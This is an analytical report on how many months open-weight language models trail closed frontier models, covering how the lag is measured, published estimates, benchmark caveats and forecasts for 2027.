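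Epoch's best guess is that distillation saves a factor of several but less than ten. If the factor is three, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about threefold. Distillation can't remove the disadvantage entirely if the closed companies keep their strongest models to themselves or to chosen customers, because other developers then can't get those models' answers to train on. Reinforcement learning is another limit, because a model that has to work through long tasks with tools learns a good deal from its own attempts, and a company needs its own training environments and chips for that.

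### Lambert's perpetual catch-up

According to Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), a new open-weight model appears every four to six months, and people announce that open models have never been so close to the frontier, as they did with GLM-5 in February. Lambert is one of the best-known advocates of open models, but he thinks these announcements are overblown each time. The closed companies then release something better, and the gap returns to about six months. He expects this cycle to continue, with the gap somewhere between six and nine months.

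He is surprised that the gap doesn't grow, since the three leading American companies have so much more compute, data and feedback from users. His tentative explanation is that performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute gives a fixed lead in performance, however large the budgets become. This would explain a steady gap only as long as the ratio stays near ten. Epoch thinks the ratio has changed little so far but could grow over the next two or three years, as American companies build enormous data centres and export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

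Lambert also suspects that public indexes make open models look better than they are. Benchmarks tend to measure what mattered when they were built, and companies with closed models have a better idea of what their customers need next. He expects open models to stay closest in coding, where there is plenty of public code to learn from and a program can check the answers. K3.1 Pro's results fit this quite well. It scored slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE in Moonshot's tests, but almost nine points below Opus 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

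He credits distillation with much of open models' past progress in catching up, but expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. He thinks that for open models to overtake the frontier, someone would have to make a fundamental discovery, such as a way to combine separately trained experts or to cut the cost of training a hundredfold. He thinks such a discovery is most likely to come from China, because so many companies there build on one another's published work.

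The gap could close more simply if a company with a lot of compute published its weights. Epoch notes that these decisions are hard to predict. Meta championed open weights in 2024 and then moved away from them, Baidu moved toward them after R1, and Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. By the end of 2026, Meta had published Muse Spark, and Amazon, which makes its own chips and rents out computing power on a vast scale, had built Ergo in about six months. Amazon's money and chips were not enough for Ergo to overtake K3.1 Pro at the first attempt, but the company says it will train larger models.

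## How far open weights trail the closed frontier, and why estimates differ

Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 175 days earlier. Two days later, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days behind the closed frontier. Other estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months. Most of this spread comes from which tests people choose and how they count the days.

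### Backward and forward lag

Let $C(t)$ be the best score that any publicly available closed model has reached by day $t$, and $O(t)$ the best score among open-weight models. The backward lag takes today's best open-weight model and looks back to the day a closed model first did as well:

$$L_{\text{back}}(t) = t - \min\{s : C(s) \ge O(t)\}$$

The forward lag takes a closed model with score $c$, released on day $s$, and measures how long it takes an open-weight model to match it:

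$$L_{\text{fwd}} = \min\{t : O(t) \ge c\} - s$$

Raschka measures the backward lag using scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He finds that R1 trailed by 130 days when DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024, so the same interval is both R1's backward lag on its release day and o1-preview's forward lag.

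The two measures differ when one open release overtakes several closed models. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, so K3.1 Pro's backward lag at release was 64 days. It also overtook Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 148 days before K3.1 Pro. Fable 5's forward lag was therefore 148 days, unless another open-weight model matched it first.

A forecaster usually wants the forward lag of today's best closed model, because it gives the date when that capability becomes downloadable. Nobody can know that lag yet, because as of 3 December no open-weight model had matched the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. An average of past forward lags covers only the closed models that open ones have already matched, so it leaves out the lags that haven't ended, some of which may turn out to be the longest.

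### The lag grows by a day every day

Until a better open-weight model appears, $O(t)$ doesn't change, and neither does the day on which a closed model first reached it. The backward lag therefore grows by one day per day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, on 3 December. New closed models widen the difference in scores but don't affect the backward lag.

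Each time a new open-weight model raises the top open-weight score, the lag drops by the time the closed frontier took to get from the old open score to the new one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release on 27 July. If no other open-weight model overtook it in the next 100 days, the lag had grown to 195 days by the time K3.1 Pro arrived and cut it to 64.

Suppose that a new open-weight leader appears every $T$ days and is always $a$ days behind on release. After $x$ days the lag is $a + x$, so its average over the interval is

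$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (a + x)\,dx = a + \frac{T}{2}$$

Lambert expects a new open-weight model to come close to the frontier every four to six months. The lag grows between these releases, so the average lag is two to three months longer than the lag on release day. If each model arrives three months behind, open weights trail by five to six months on average. A release-day estimate of three months and a typical estimate of half a year can therefore both be right.

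Irregular releases make the average longer still. For intervals of different lengths it becomes

$$a + \frac{\overline{T^2}}{2\,\overline{T}}$$

where the bars stand for averages over the intervals. Intervals that alternate between one month and seven have the same mean length as regular intervals of four months, but they add 3.1 months to the lag instead of 2, because most days fall in the long intervals.

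### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch plotted the best open score and the best overall score over time, then averaged the time between the two lines at every score both had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3). Epoch rounded this to three months in its headline.

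Epoch AI estimated the gap again in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and measured how long closed models had been clearly better. The average was four months, and the average difference in scores was 8 points. The first study averages over scores and the second over days, so the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind.

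A spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model doing the same. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart. Open models trailed by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders are not supposed to see.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied Raschka's rule to another Artificial Analysis index. Of 324 open-weight models, only 23 beat every earlier one. The latest of these at the time, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind.

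Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla advocates for open models, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch's.

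In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured forward lags for SemiAnalysis. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose new benchmarks for each, and ran most of the tests themselves. In the current era, where models work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

Two further estimates concern cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models break into simulated networks step by step. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost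 seven months before it. Epoch AI keeps a separate index for cyber capabilities, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model in October 2026. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives a lag of six to seven months on that index at that time.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, averaged over scores | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | 4 months |
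| 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Time between closed and open models passing each threshold | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at release | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on agent tests | 4.8 and 6 months |
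| Mozilla | September 2026 | Trends fitted to METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

Several of these estimates include GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind the closed frontier on a general index, four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven on simulated networks. It took six months to pass GPT-5.2 on agent tests. The model and its release date are the same in all of these estimates, so the differences come entirely from the tests and the rules for comparing scores.

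### What counts as a match

Benchmark scores are noisy, so researchers have to decide how close two models' scores must be to count as equal. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times, each time drawing a new set at random from the original results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every model's score. If an open-weight model beat a closed one in at least 5% of these draws, Epoch counted it as having caught up.

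This rule favours open-weight models, because a model that is probably slightly worse still counts as equal. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag in 2026 rose from four months to six.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the rule can matter. In the October 2025 data, Epoch AI treated it as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model when Meta released Llama in July 2024. By that measure, open models had briefly caught up. But Llama scored 128.1, compared with 130.0 for Claude and 128.4 for GPT-4o. A strict comparison therefore puts it behind both, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days before Llama came out. Raschka also gives 71 days for this model, using a different index.

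The difference in scores offers a rough check on these estimates. Epoch AI finds that the closed frontier has advanced by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models need almost seven months to gain the 8 points by which open models trailed in early 2026. This is closer to the strict result of six months than to the headline figure of four. Six months is the better estimate of how long closed models have been ahead at all, though four is a fair estimate of how long they have been clearly ahead.

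### Public and private tests

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that training a model on tasks like those in a public benchmark can raise its score a lot. If open-weight developers do more of this than closed developers, public benchmarks will understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to score worse on private benchmarks and warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason.

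The 17 benchmarks suggest that public tests understate the lag by about four months, but the public and private tests differ in more than privacy. For example, all the pure reasoning benchmarks were private, so open models may have done worse on the private tests partly because reasoning is harder for them. Some of the private tests were also not fully private, because a company receives the questions when its closed model is tested through an API.

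The lag clearly depends on the subject being tested. Both cyber estimates go up to seven months, and open-weight models were also about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Lambert expects open models to stay closest in coding, so a general index with a lot of coding would show a shorter lag than one built around computer security or spatial reasoning.

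Even private tests are an imperfect measure of how useful a model is for work. Cloutier and colleagues report that K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the limits of benchmarks. This is only one company's preference, but the company had good reason to trust its own tests.

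### Missing models and revised scores

In October 2025, the best open-weight score in Epoch AI's index came from the May version of R1, because newer models had too few test results to be included. Epoch said this probably made the gap look larger than it was, and expected models such as gpt-oss-120b to improve on R1.

Epoch AI was right about the gap but wrong about gpt-oss-120b. In the table it published in May 2026, gpt-oss-120b has 140.8 points, below R1 with 142.2 and a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 with 145.8. In Epoch AI's later record of the closed frontier, OpenAI's o1 was the first model to pass R1's score, in December 2024, and o3 was the first to pass the Qwen model's, in April 2025. On a strict comparison at the end of October 2025, including the Qwen model would have cut the backward lag from about ten months to six and a half.

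Missing tests affect comparisons of single benchmarks even more. If the first open-weight model that could pass a threshold was never tested on that benchmark, the measured lag extends until another open-weight model is tested and passes. The comparison of 17 benchmarks excludes thresholds where an important model was probably missing, but this requires a judgement about each threshold. Closed models may also pass thresholds earlier by luck if testers run more closed models than open ones.

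Scores for old models also change when an index is updated. GPT-5 has 150 points in both the October and May editions of Epoch's table, but the May 2025 version of R1 rose from 139.6 to 142.2. The difference between them shrank by 2.6 points, or about two months at 14 points a year, although neither model had changed. The two studies' average differences of 7 and 8 points are therefore on slightly different scales.

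Applying a new index to old models can also distort the history, so very long lags before 2025 on a current index deserve little trust. On the version that yaroslavvb used, DeepSeek-V3 trailed by 9.8 months at its release in December 2024, the longest lag of any leading open-weight model. On Epoch's October 2025 scores, the first closed models to pass V3's score, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out only 105 days before it. yaroslavvb explains that the index relies on today's hard benchmarks, where old models all score low and their order is noisy. He left out a small model called Solar Mini because it ranked above Llama 2 70B and Mixtral.

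In September 2026, Artificial Analysis moved the same index to a new version. K3 had scored 57 in July, three points behind Fable 5. On the new version, it scored 44, nine points behind Fable 5.1. The gap widened partly because K3 was compared with a newer closed model and partly because the tests changed, but the scores alone can't show how much each contributed. The index Raschka used is meant to avoid this problem.

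### Hosting and effort

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and not every host runs it correctly. A software bug or heavily compressed weights can lower its score without anyone noticing. Meta blamed hosts for some of Llama 4's poor results.

To keep private questions out of training data, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own servers and use other hosts that promise to keep no records. Bad hosting is therefore most likely to affect private tests, and it may explain part of the longer lag they show. AISI also used outside hosts. It did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its results probably understate their performance slightly.

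The token limit can also affect the estimated lag. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. When it repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, so the token limit is unlikely to have caused the four- and five-month lags.

The results from the simulated networks are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the 11th of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to carry out such a long plan. AISI also had few of these networks, so it considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one.

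### Closed models before their release

The closed frontier includes only models that the public can use. Companies have their models for some time before release, so open weights trail the companies' internal models by longer. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model underlying Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, which would mean Fable 5 came out 114 days after training ended.

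Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Amazon published it, or about 289 days behind counting from the end of Fable 5's training. But the 289-day figure compares the end of Fable 5's training with the day Amazon published Ergo's weights. Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before December, and a fair comparison would subtract that time.

Release dates are the right basis for estimating when the public will be able to download a capability it can already rent. Measuring how far OpenAI is ahead of DeepSeek requires the dates on which training ended, which companies rarely publish. If closed companies begin to hold their best models back for longer, the gap between release dates could shrink while the gap between training dates grows. Epoch AI also warns of this, since its index covers only models with enough public test results.

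A short lag behind older models also doesn't show how far open models trail the newest ones. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

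### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The first era also fits this pattern if the gap is measured from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, since an open-weight model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo about 20 months later.

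Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the third depends on which closed model marks the start of the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. If GPT-5.2 is used instead, the third catch-up took six months and the catch-up time no longer halves. The measure also covers only the time until an open-weight model passes the first closed model of an era, so it leaves out any lead that newer closed models have by then. For example, OpenAI had already released o3 by the time the updated R1 passed o1-preview.

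Other sources disagree even about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. yaroslavvb finds that it peaked near ten months with DeepSeek-V3 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. DeepSeek published V3 and R1 less than a month apart. The backward lag drops sharply when an open release is a large step forward, so it will trend down if measured from just before R1 and up if measured from just after.

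The evidence that the gap is narrowing is better for cyber tasks, because AISI used similar tests throughout. It measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for those released in spring 2026. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag in general capability at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. When Moonshot announced K3, Interconnects judged that the lag had fallen to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. This was a commentator's impression, and it described the lag on a release day, when it is always shortest.

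These estimates are consistent with a lag that has fluctuated between about two and ten months since mid-2024. The lag probably narrowed during 2026, but much of the narrowing came from frequent releases. Moonshot alone published K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro within ten months, and shorter intervals between releases reduce the average lag even if each new model arrives as far behind as the last.

A gap in scores also doesn't translate directly into time, because a few points near the top of a difficult test may take longer to gain than twenty points lower down. Mozilla's July 2026 announcement that the performance gap had narrowed to 3% can therefore mislead readers about how quickly open models are catching up. Mozilla was more careful in a September chart caption, writing that "the gap resets every release cycle."

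### Downloadable and runnable

All these lags count the time until the weights become public, but few people who download a model as large as K3 can run it. Mozilla charted the best open-weight models by the hardware they need, using Artificial Analysis index scores from 1 September 2026. The best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the leading closed model. According to Tom's Hardware, the best that fits on one server scored 52.6, about ten points behind the leader, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 40, about 23 points behind. Mozilla's one-server category evidently excluded K3, although a server with eight of the largest chips can hold it.

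GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, scored about 51 on a closely related version of the index. The best open-weight model that fits on one server therefore roughly matched the closed frontier of six months earlier. A user with only one GPU would be further behind, and even that GPU can be an expensive data-centre chip. Inkling-Small, a smaller model from Thinking Machines Lab, fits on a single B300 but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, several times what any gaming card has.

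In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one NVIDIA RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Two months later, Epoch estimated that open-weight models of any size were about three months behind, so being limited to one gaming card added roughly three to nine months. This range is approximate because the two studies used different tests. Epoch also warned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. If developers stopped releasing small models, or if the best methods came to require a trillion parameters, the lag on gaming cards could also grow while the lag for open-weight models of any size stayed the same.

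Most people who can't run a large model at home can still rent one. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But renters give up much of the control that open weights offer. A company with its own server gets that control on the day the weights are released, while someone with one gaming graphics card may have to wait most of a year for a model of similar quality that the card can run.

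## Forecasting when a frontier capability will reach open weights

In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, predicted the day open-weight models would catch up with closed ones. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), he plotted the backward lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to it and extended forward reached zero around 3 December.

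He did not take the date very seriously. When he repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks from the same company, the average lag stayed at just under five months. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had grown moderately. The data could therefore support a forecast that the gap would close by Christmas or that it would not close at all, depending on the choice of benchmark.

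### What happened by 3 December

On the day itself, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days behind. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model. These figures come from a different index, so they don't strictly settle Dborin's forecast. Raschka used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate from item response theory, a method from exam marking. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models given different tests can be compared on one scale. The Intelligence Index instead combines a fixed set of tests, though Artificial Analysis has changed the set since June.

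The forecast missed by too much for this to matter. In late November, Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the current Intelligence Index and K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A lag of zero would have required an open-weight model with more than 65 points. The flat average of just under five months was closer, missing by less than two months, although it too covered different tests.

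Dborin's straight line would have been a poor fit even with better data, because the backward lag grows between releases and then drops. The line gives a rough average of past lags but doesn't help much in predicting the date or size of the next drop. A short lag is also much easier to reach than a lag of zero, which requires an open-weight model to beat every closed model available that day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later.

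### Starting from one closed model

A more useful forecast estimates when an open-weight model will reach a particular score, such as Fable 5.2's 368 on the Progress Index. The forward lag starts on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Past forward lags give a first estimate. In the table below, the figures for agent and reasoning tests come from Cloutier and colleagues, and the others from Raschka's dates. The last column shows when an open-weight model would reach 368 if the lag were the same this time.

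| Closed model | Tests | Forward lag | Same lag for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Progress Index | 130 days | 19 March 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent tests | 4.8 months | Early April |
| Claude Fable 5 | Progress Index | 148 days | 6 April |
| GPT-5.2 | Agent tests | 6 months | 9 May |
| o1-preview | Reasoning tests | 8.5 months | Late July |

The middle value gives a forecast of early April 2027. This forecast is based on only five lags for four models, and o1-preview appears twice because its lag differs by four months between the two indexes.

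Adding the shorter lags that Raschka measures on release day, such as K3.1 Pro's 64 days, would be a mistake because they are backward lags. They are measured from whichever closed model the new release matched, whereas a forecaster has to choose the target in advance. The 130 days for o1-preview comes from the same kind of calculation, so it may also be a little short.

### Gaps that have not closed yet

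The table is also biased because it leaves out lags that haven't ended. Fable 5.2's had lasted 24 days by 3 December.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that half of all frontier capabilities take three months to reach open weights and the other half take nine, so the true average is six. Closed companies introduce one of each kind every month. Now look at the 24 capabilities that are between 0 and 11 months old. Of the quick ones, open weights have matched the nine that are at least three months old. Of the slow ones, they have matched only the three that are at least nine months old. The average of the finished lags is

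$$\frac{9 \times 3 + 3 \times 9}{12} = 4.5 \text{ months}$$

which is a month and a half too short. The slow cases are missing precisely because they are slow.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their standard solution works here too. For each length of time at which some lag ended, take the number $n_i$ of cases that had lasted that long and the number $d_i$ that ended there. The estimated share of lags longer than $t$ is then

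$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In the example, 18 capabilities are at least three months old, and nine of these reached open weights at three months, so $S$ falls to one half. Three of the remaining nine are at least nine months old, and all three reached open weights at nine months, so $S$ falls to zero. Half the lags are therefore three months and half are nine, which gives the correct average of six months. The unfinished cases count in the estimate up to their current ages.

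This calculation uses only a handful of real lags, so it can't give a precise answer, but it shows the direction of the error. A forecast for Fable 5.2 should be somewhat later than early April unless there is a specific reason to think open developers have sped up.

### What a smooth trend predicts

Another way to get a date is to ask how fast scores rise. K3.1 Pro needs 31 more points to reach 368. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored between 323 and 336, since it was the first closed model to reach Ergo's 323 but did not reach K3.1 Pro's 337. The closed frontier therefore gained between 32 and 45 points in the 153 days up to Fable 5.2's release. If the open-weight record rises at the same speed from 4 November, it needs between

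$$\frac{31}{45} \times 153 \approx 105 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{31}{32} \times 153 \approx 148$$

days. That is some time between 17 February and 1 April 2027.

This is a reasonable estimate of the pace, but probably nobody will publish a model on the day the line crosses 368. If a serious contender comes out every three months, waiting for the next one adds about six weeks on average, and more if that release falls short.

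### Counting releases instead

A release-by-release forecast deals with both problems. It divides the future into periods and assigns two chances to each. One is the chance $s_i$ that a developer publishes the weights of a serious contender, and the other is the chance $q_i$ that the contender reaches 368, given that nobody has done so before. The chance that someone succeeds within the first $n$ periods is

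$$P_n = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - s_i q_i)$$

Forecasts work better for periods than for single models because releases come in clusters. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis noted in *Recent open weights model launches* that all three leading open-weight models had come out in the previous week. Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro tied at 54 points, and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 52. A forecaster who counted these as three independent attempts to beat a score of 60 would have been too confident, since developers who publish in the same week have had access to the same papers, chips and closed models.

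In every two-month period of 2026, at least one leading developer released a large open-weight model, which would justify a value of $s$ close to 100%. The table uses 80% because some developers have begun to withhold their best models. It uses a lower value for the first period because Amazon has already released Ergo in that period, and Ergo fell short.

The chance of success is harder to judge. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked, or 7%, beat every earlier one. Most of the 324 were never meant to lead, so 7% is too low for a flagship model. But flagships can also fall short, as Ergo did when it scored 14 points below K3.1 Pro. Beating the record also wouldn't be enough here, because the target is 31 points above the record.

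| Period | Contender published | Reaches 368 if published | Chance that someone has reached 368 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to January 2027 | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| February to March | 80% | 25% | 22% |
| April to May | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| June to July | 80% | 55% | 72% |
| August to September | 80% | 60% | 86% |
| October to November | 80% | 65% | 93% |

The percentages in the middle columns are judgements, and another careful forecaster could easily differ by 15 points on any of them. With these values, open-weight models have an even chance of reaching the level by the end of May 2027, a little under seven months after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The smooth trend predicted that they would reach it by 1 April at the latest, but with these values the chance by then is only about one in five.

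News also affects the two methods' forecasts differently. If February and March pass without a contender, a trend line fitted to two years of data barely moves. The release-by-release forecast included a 22% chance of success by the end of March, and without success by then, the chance by the end of May falls from 50% to 36%. If Moonshot announces a model in the meantime, the forecaster can raise the 80% to near certainty. Metro Libre reported that Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, which gave anyone watching 12 days' notice.

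The formula treats the periods as independent, but a chip shortage or a policy change would affect all of them together. Shared risks like these mostly raise the chance of a very late date. If there is a one-in-four chance of some change that halves the chance of a contender in every period, the chance of success by the end of May falls only from 50% to 45%, but the chance that nobody has succeeded by the end of November 2027 nearly doubles, from 7% to 13%.

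Open weights could reach 368 and still be behind, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep releasing new models. Cloutier and colleagues found that in the current era the two companies have released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the era that began with ChatGPT. At the current rate, they will release about four more by the end of May.

### What others expect

Published forecasts mostly concern the size of the gap, so they have to be converted into dates. Lambert expects the gap to stay between six and nine months. If open weights take that long to match Fable 5.2, they will do so between 9 May and 9 August 2027, which is fairly close to the dates in the table.

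Tom's Hardware estimated in late November that the gap between Chinese and Western models, which had been three to six months, could grow to nine months. The article gives good reasons to expect a wider gap but doesn't explain the nine-month estimate.

By contrast, if the catch-up time halves again, as Cloutier and colleagues' pattern implies, the first model of the next era will lead for only about two and a half months. This forecast is hard to apply to Fable 5.2 because nobody can say yet whether that model belongs to a new era. The pattern also rests on far fewer data points than Dborin's line, which failed.

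### Estimating what fine-tuning will add

An updated version of a model may score higher than the original did on release day. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro only 100 days after K3. So if a new base model released in February scores 360, the forecaster should raise the probability that the capability reaches open weights in May or June, when the developer may well publish an update.

Gains by outsiders matter most in narrow areas where a developer has held a model back. The developer can estimate these before publishing, because it can do the fine-tuning first. OpenAI did this in 2025 for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In general terms, the method went like this:

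1. Choose the areas where misuse would do the most damage. OpenAI chose biology and cybersecurity.
2. Fine-tune the model to be as capable as possible in those areas, as a skilled and well-funded attacker might.
3. Compare the result with the best closed models and with open-weight models that people can already download.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both areas. It may have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but it did not advance the open frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

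Comparing a fine-tuned model with existing open-weight models is useful for forecasting. If the fine-tuned model can do no more than they can, publishing it doesn't bring forward the date of a dangerous capability. Testing the unmodified model can't establish this, because it may refuse the task or may not have been trained on it.

The estimate is a decent guide to the first few months, because OpenAI had better training software and more experience with reinforcement learning than almost any outsider. It then goes out of date, because outsiders can keep working on published weights for years, with methods that don't exist yet. DeepSeek's V3, for example, gained 31 points in software engineering, 24 of them after the first month. A developer's own fine-tuning therefore shows the least that others will eventually achieve, and a forecaster should raise the estimate as better methods appear.

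We can make a similar but simpler estimate for K3.1 Pro. Judging by Moonshot's unrestricted version, a fine-tuner who restored everything the company had removed would gain about ten points on its cyber test. Any further gain would require adding something new.

### Suppliers that withhold their weights

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, on 16 November 2026 without releasing its weights. Earlier Qwen flagships had been open, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that Alibaba said it would soon make smaller versions available. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes one such version, whose weights Alibaba had published for local use by 4 December.

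Alibaba's decision removes one contender from the forecast for 368, though perhaps not a strong one. On Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 48.5 to K3.1 Pro's 67.2. The decision changes little for someone with a single gaming card, because Alibaba is still releasing the small models.

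DeepSeek has kept its options open. On 3 December it published a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three levels, separately for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains the levels:

| Level | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
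|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Passes the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to those, but below the frontier | Extra analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As L2, plus written evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

When DeepSeek plans to publish a model's weights, it tests the model without the safeguards it runs on its own servers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). That makes sense, because those safeguards don't come with the download. The test is still weaker than OpenAI's if it leaves out fine-tuning.

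The policy restricts a follower much less than a leader. By the time DeepSeek could match Fable 5.2, Anthropic and OpenAI will probably have better models, so DeepSeek's model would be at L2 in most areas and would need the committee's approval but not the extra evidence. A model's level can also fall when a competitor publishes. If Moonshot publishes a model that is strong in cybersecurity, a DeepSeek model that would have been at L2 the day before may drop to L1. The policy therefore adds some delay and a small chance of refusal to the forecast. It matters more if the expected lag is zero, because a model that beat the closed frontier would be at L3.

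The change of tone may matter more than the rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that even the company's most powerful models would be open, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. The same article quotes a statement in DeepSeek's document that it doesn't mean any model is switching to closed weights. That can be consistent with Liang's promise, but the promise now has conditions.

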